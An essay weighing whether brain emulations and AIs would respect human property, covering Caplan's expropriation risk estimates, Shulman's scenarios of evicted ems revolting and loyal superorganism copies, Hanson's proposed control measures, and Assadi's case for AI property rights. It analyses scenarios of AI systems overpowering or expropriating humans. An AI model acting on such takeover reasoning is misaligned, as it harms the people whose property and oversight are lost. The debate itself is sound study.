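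In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander worries about where the pursuit of profit would lead. He describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys a car to drive her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the workers with robots, then the inventor and the chief executive with algorithms. Later, banks that lend only to increase their own value replace its human shareholders, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other companies. If every firm did the same, the economy could keep growing and even colonize space without any human taking part. Alexander thinks such an economy would be "utterly pointless" and regards Hanson's em economy as an early stage of it.

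However, owners would be harder to remove than workers, because a company can save money by replacing an employee but can't fire a shareholder. People stop being owners when they sell, spend their wealth, or have it expropriated, and their share can also shrink if other investors reinvest more. At the growth rates in the table, the human share would take about six years to fall below 1%, but Hanson expects the em era to last only one or two years.

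People would lose their importance as customers much sooner. When another reader asked what all the ems would produce, Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly makes what its members need to subsist. For ems, that means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. Whether such an economy is pointless depends on whether ems' lives are worth living, and Hanson thinks they would be. Someone would probably still make things for human owners, because if those owners spent a quarter of their returns, then after a year they would be spending about a tenth of all investment returns, in an economy 4,096 times its original size.

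## Whether ems would respect human property

Fast growth can't help human shareholders if the ems who run the courts and police decide to seize their property without fair payment. Hanson thinks ems would leave human property alone, even if they weren't fond of humans, because they would need the same laws to protect their own.

### Choosing a country to retire in

Hanson made the general argument about robots in 2009. When he asked his undergraduates what sort of future robots they would want, most chose weak ones that were short, stupid, short-lived and easily killed. Experts at a workshop he attended cared most that robots should have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were focused on the wrong traits, and compared the choice to picking a country to move to. An emigrant looks for capable people who will trade with her and not rob her, and rarely checks how they answer surveys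 about their values.

Hanson expects that once robots are far more capable than people, everyone will be like a retiree moving to another country, who no longer needs marketable skills but still needs low prices and protection from theft. He thinks it will then matter most that robots obey the law well enough to respect our property, and that our prospects will be best if they use the same law among themselves.

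Engineers who could make a robot value the law could presumably make it value other things too, so the choice between law and values is partly false for designed machines. The choice is more real for ems, because their values come from the people who were willing to be scanned.

In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans become the retirees of the new world. He argues that we don't kill today's retirees and take their savings partly because that would threaten the legal, financial and political systems we all rely on, and partly because we have many social ties to them. His hope depends on ems relying on the same institutions as humans, or on closely connected ones, and keeping many direct ties to humans. If ems had their own courts and currency, they could cancel human claims without putting their own at risk.

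*Retiring Humans* describes how Hanson tried the analogy on about 70 retired people. Many of them still thought that only empathy stops the rest of us from killing retirees, or invading Mexico, to take their stuff. He believes they overlooked the economic reasons not to.

Hanson admits a gap in the analogy, since workers today expect to retire but no em expects to become a biological human. He answers that retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways. An em that had stopped working might run slowly to save money, and would then see the world change as bewilderingly fast as humans would. Retired ems would want a firm rule against robbing those who don't work, so humans might find allies among them.

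### Small risks over a thousand years

Caplan objects that ems would have a very long time to change their minds. They would experience millennia in one human year, so a small risk in each em generation adds up. He calculates that if each generation has a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year is around 40%.

If the risk in each generation is independent of the others, the chance over *n* generations is 1 − 0.995^*n*. Caplan's 40% implies about 100 generations a year. But a kilo-em lives through 1,000 years in one calendar year, or 40 generations of 25 years each, which gives a risk of 18%. If the em era lasts two years, the total risk is 33% at 40 generations a year and 63% at 100.

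None of these numbers is reassuring, but they all depend on the 0.5% figure, for which Caplan gives no evidence. If the risk were 0.05% per generation, the chance over 40 generations would be 2%.

The assumption that the risk in each generation is independent also matters a lot. Suppose there is a 10% chance that em institutions are fragile, with a 5% risk of expropriation in every generation, and a 90% chance that they are sound, with no risk. The first generation still faces a 0.5% risk, as in Caplan's example. But the risk over 100 generations is only about 10%, because each generation that passes safely makes it more likely that the institutions are sound. The risk could also grow with time. The first ems would have living parents and friends among the humans, and after a few subjective centuries those ties might mean very little.

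Hanson replied that Caplan had read more reassurance into his words than he could offer. He wrote that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two of the em era. Caplan answered, again at Econlib, that guarantees weren't the issue. He said his argument implied that ems would probably wipe humans out about a year into the era, and asked which step was wrong. Hanson's reply doesn't identify one. Caplan isn't worried, because he expects employers to select docile ems.

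### What evicted ems would do

In 2009 Hanson acknowledged that a country might worry about immigrants unhappy enough to revolt. Carl Shulman argued in *"Evicting" Brain Emulations* (2008) that ems could easily be that unhappy. When investors pay to train a better worker, copies of that worker can pay more for hardware, and older ems on near-subsistence wages lose the hardware they run on.

Shulman imagines a Google server farm that runs millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all expert in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of another programmer, Bob, already know the new one. The Alices realize that Google will soon evict them, which would kill any without savings. They could submit, or they could use politics and violence to take capital from its owners. Many other ems would expect to be evicted next and might join them.

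Numbers, ability and access to weapons often matter more in such a fight than legal title, and ems would have the advantage in all three. Shulman concluded that owners would probably lose their capital unless they could reliably make ems obey even when obedience meant death. But whoever had that much control over ems could also use them to set up a single power that ruled the world, which would put other human owners in danger too.

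Hanson replied the next day, in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*, that neither extreme was necessary. In many poor societies, people with ordinary personalities have accepted mass slavery, starvation and the killing of elderly people who could no longer work, and few of those societies were totalitarian. He also suggested ways to prevent revolts:

- Lenders could track and disable the bodies of ems that were due to lose them.
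- They could introduce better workers slowly, so that the losers had no obvious moment to rise together.
- They could keep copies that would become obsolete at the same time away from each other.
- They could train each clan in several skills, so that no clan depended on one programming language.
- They could choose ems that had never revolted, even in simulated tests.
- Other copies of the same em could own the hardware and decide when to switch it off.

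Hanson didn't know which method would work best, but he was willing to bet that something would. Shulman agreed that such methods could work, but said his point was that the scenario needs powerful methods of control. Hanson answered that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check work histories, and that neither practice comes close to producing a totalitarian world.

Hanson seems right about that, but his historical examples support him less well. In most of those societies, the soldiers who kept order lived better than the people they guarded, whereas em soldiers might face eviction themselves.

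Hanson briefly mentions another option that looks better than the rest, which is for lenders to guarantee every em a minimum retirement, perhaps an endless life in a cheap, slow virtual reality. If the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, the hardware of a single kilo-em could run a million retirees at a thousandth of human speed. An Alice with that guarantee would have much less to fight for. She would also expect to become a slow, idle holder of a small claim on the economy, roughly as a human would be, so she would have a reason to protect such claims. Hanson expects em cultures that can avoid these guarantees without many revolts to have a substantial competitive advantage. But each retiree would cost only a millionth as much to run as a working kilo-em, so the saving looks too small to matter much.

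### Copies that would die for each other

Revolts often fail because each rebel would prefer someone else to take the risks. Closely related ems might not have this problem. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, uses the term "superorganisms" for groups of related ems whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned toward, the view that a person survives teleportation that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. An em who believed this might not mind deletion much if another copy carried on. Superorganisms made up of such ems would be highly productive because they could run spurs and risky training experiments without objections from the copies they deleted. When wages are close to subsistence, even a modest productivity advantage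 could let them push other ems out of the market.

Superorganisms could also trust their members. A superorganism could test a saved copy's loyalties exhaustively, staff an army or police force with duplicates of it, and replace each duplicate with a fresh one before its values drifted. Shulman gives the example of a first strike that would destroy an enemy but leave the attacker with only 10% of its population. Ordinary people would see that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace its losses using hardware taken from the enemy. He also saw possible benefits, since loyal copies from rival states could inspect each other's territory and enforce treaties.

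If Shulman is right, Hanson's argument loses its main support. Hanson expects ems to respect human property because they need property law to deal with each other, but members of a superorganism would need it much less.

Hanson responds in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain. Both evolution and human organizations achieve strong loyalty in small groups such as teams, but much less in large ones such as nations. A group that keeps resetting its members to one saved version also gives up a lot of innovation, because it may be impossible to merge what separate copies learn. Property, contracts and trade would provide most of the same gains more easily, especially as an em can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. Even a superorganism would need property rights against other ems. Hanson concludes that em organizations might be somewhat larger than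 ours but would not span the world.

This is a good argument against a single superorganism that takes over everything. But ems could expropriate humans with much less unity. A few hundred of the thousand or so leading clans, acting together, could probably overpower biological humans. They might still hold back if each clan feared what the others would do to it afterwards.

### Whether the useless would be next

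That fear is central to Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* (2026), which proposes letting AIs earn wages and own property so that they have something to lose if property stops being secure. Assadi refers readers to Hanson's 2009 argument. He works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs.

Assadi's example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it all, and they would win any war that followed. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next and stop working and investing. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, he also cites Soviet Russia after 1917, where industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40% after the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories.

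Filan doubts that this would protect people who do nothing useful. Property rights encourage useful agents to work, invest and cooperate, so robbing the useless needn't discourage anyone whose work matters. AIs could adopt the rule that only those who contribute keep their property. Assadi replies that today's useful AIs will one day be useless too, and if they help to establish that rule, they will eventually lose their own savings under it. Even the best AIs, who would have nothing to fear from the rule, might hold back from taking human property because weaker AIs would then refuse to work for the same wages.

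The Russian evidence is weak on the point they disagree on, because Russia was also fighting a civil war and the Bolsheviks took grain and factories from people who were producing things. Japan's land reform after the Second World War is closer to Filan's case. The government made landlords sell their land to tenant farmers for very little, and the economy then grew very fast.

In one way, Assadi's reply applies even better to ems than to AIs. Shulman's Alices become obsolete within months of calendar time, so a working em would often think about obsolescence. But an em protects property in general only if it owns some, and near-subsistence wages may leave it with no savings to lose. The argument is much stronger if em wages settle at several times the cost of hardware, or if ems have a guaranteed retirement, than if wages settle 1% above that cost.

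A different argument for AI rights gives people a more active part. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein use game theory to argue that present law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering the other even though conflict would harm both. Rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm would let them make many small trades instead, and each side would lose future trades by attacking. This argument assumes that AIs still want human labour. When a reader of the paper asked whether AIs would soon own everything, the reply was that much depends on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods. Ems would lose little by doing without human labour, so Assadi's version, which lets people live purely as owners, is the relevant one for Hanson's scenario.

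### Better coordination and partial theft

Assadi accepts that AIs able to coordinate perfectly would not need property rights. He doubts they could, because even fully rational parties hide information from each other and struggle to commit themselves to future actions. He also does not think that merely being better at coordination leads to theft. Amazon, for example, is far more sophisticated than a man selling ice cream on the beach, but it does not take his property.

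Filan suspects that some ways of dealing with others are beyond humans, just as trade is beyond ants, because it would be a strange coincidence if human trade were the limit. His best example is simulating another party in detail, which AXRP's guest agrees would be valuable for testing whether a business partner would commit fraud. Ems could offer copies of themselves for such tests, but a human who had never been scanned could not. She might be shut out of the most trusted kinds of deal while keeping the right to make simpler ones.

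Tasmania is the hardest historical case for Assadi's argument. In his account, rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology. European settlers found no government to negotiate with, killed many of the Tasmanians, and sent most of the survivors to a penal colony. He argues that the gap in technology was exceptionally large and that the two groups had never shared a system of property. Filan points out that the gap between humans and AIs will eventually be that large too. Assadi answers that humans and AIs will have shared a legal system for a long time by then. Ems would start inside the human legal system, as former humans with contracts and bank accounts.

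The Cherokees are a harder case for him. They had treaties with the United States and had adopted modern farming and a similar system of government, but Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway. Assadi calls this irrational, because it made other tribes less willing to trust American promises and so made later wars worse. He may be right, but then Hanson's argument shows at most that expropriation would be a mistake, and over a thousand subjective years somebody might make it. Filan worries about a chain reaction, in which each AI has perhaps a 0.5% chance of taking human property and the first theft makes the next one easier. Assadi hopes AIs would police each other.

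Ems might also take only part of what people own. Assadi thinks Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, which pressed tribes to give up most of their land in return for tools and training, was economically rational though not necessarily just. Suppose ems took a tenth of human wealth once every subjective century. For kilo-ems a century passes in about five weeks, so they would do this ten times a year and leave people with about 35% of their wealth. If human wealth otherwise grew 1,923-fold in that year, as in the earlier table, people would still be about 670 times richer. If it otherwise grew 7%, they would lose more than 60% of what they had.

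Assadi estimates the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Most of the risk that would remain with property rights comes from the possibility that one AI, or one tightly coordinated group, quickly outgrows the rest of the economy and no longer needs anyone else's trust.

### Institutions that no longer need people

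People could also lose control of their property without a revolt. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Once machines can do what people do, these institutions have less reason to serve people, even if every machine does what its developer wants.

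Two commonly proposed remedies are for people to own index funds and for governments to tax AI. Index funds can miss new kinds of assets, though, and both remedies rely on the state, which is one of the institutions that would need people less. Property already depends entirely on the state, as sceptics point out, but this dependence is riskier for people who live only on their savings, because they couldn't recover from losing them even once by working.

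Income can also belong to someone in name only. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them. Critics of the comparison note that it took a civil war, an execution and a revolution for British kings to lose their power. Still, the royal family has kept its palaces in the centuries since, and Hanson hopes for something somewhat similar for humans, a comfortable life away from the centre of the em economy.

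Sharing a legal system with ems would give humans some protection, because ems couldn't easily cancel a human's shares without weakening their own property rights. It would protect humans much less against taxes that move money from rich humans to poor ems. Ems could vote for such a tax and raise it every subjective decade, and if it applied to everyone equally, courts would have no grounds to treat it as theft.
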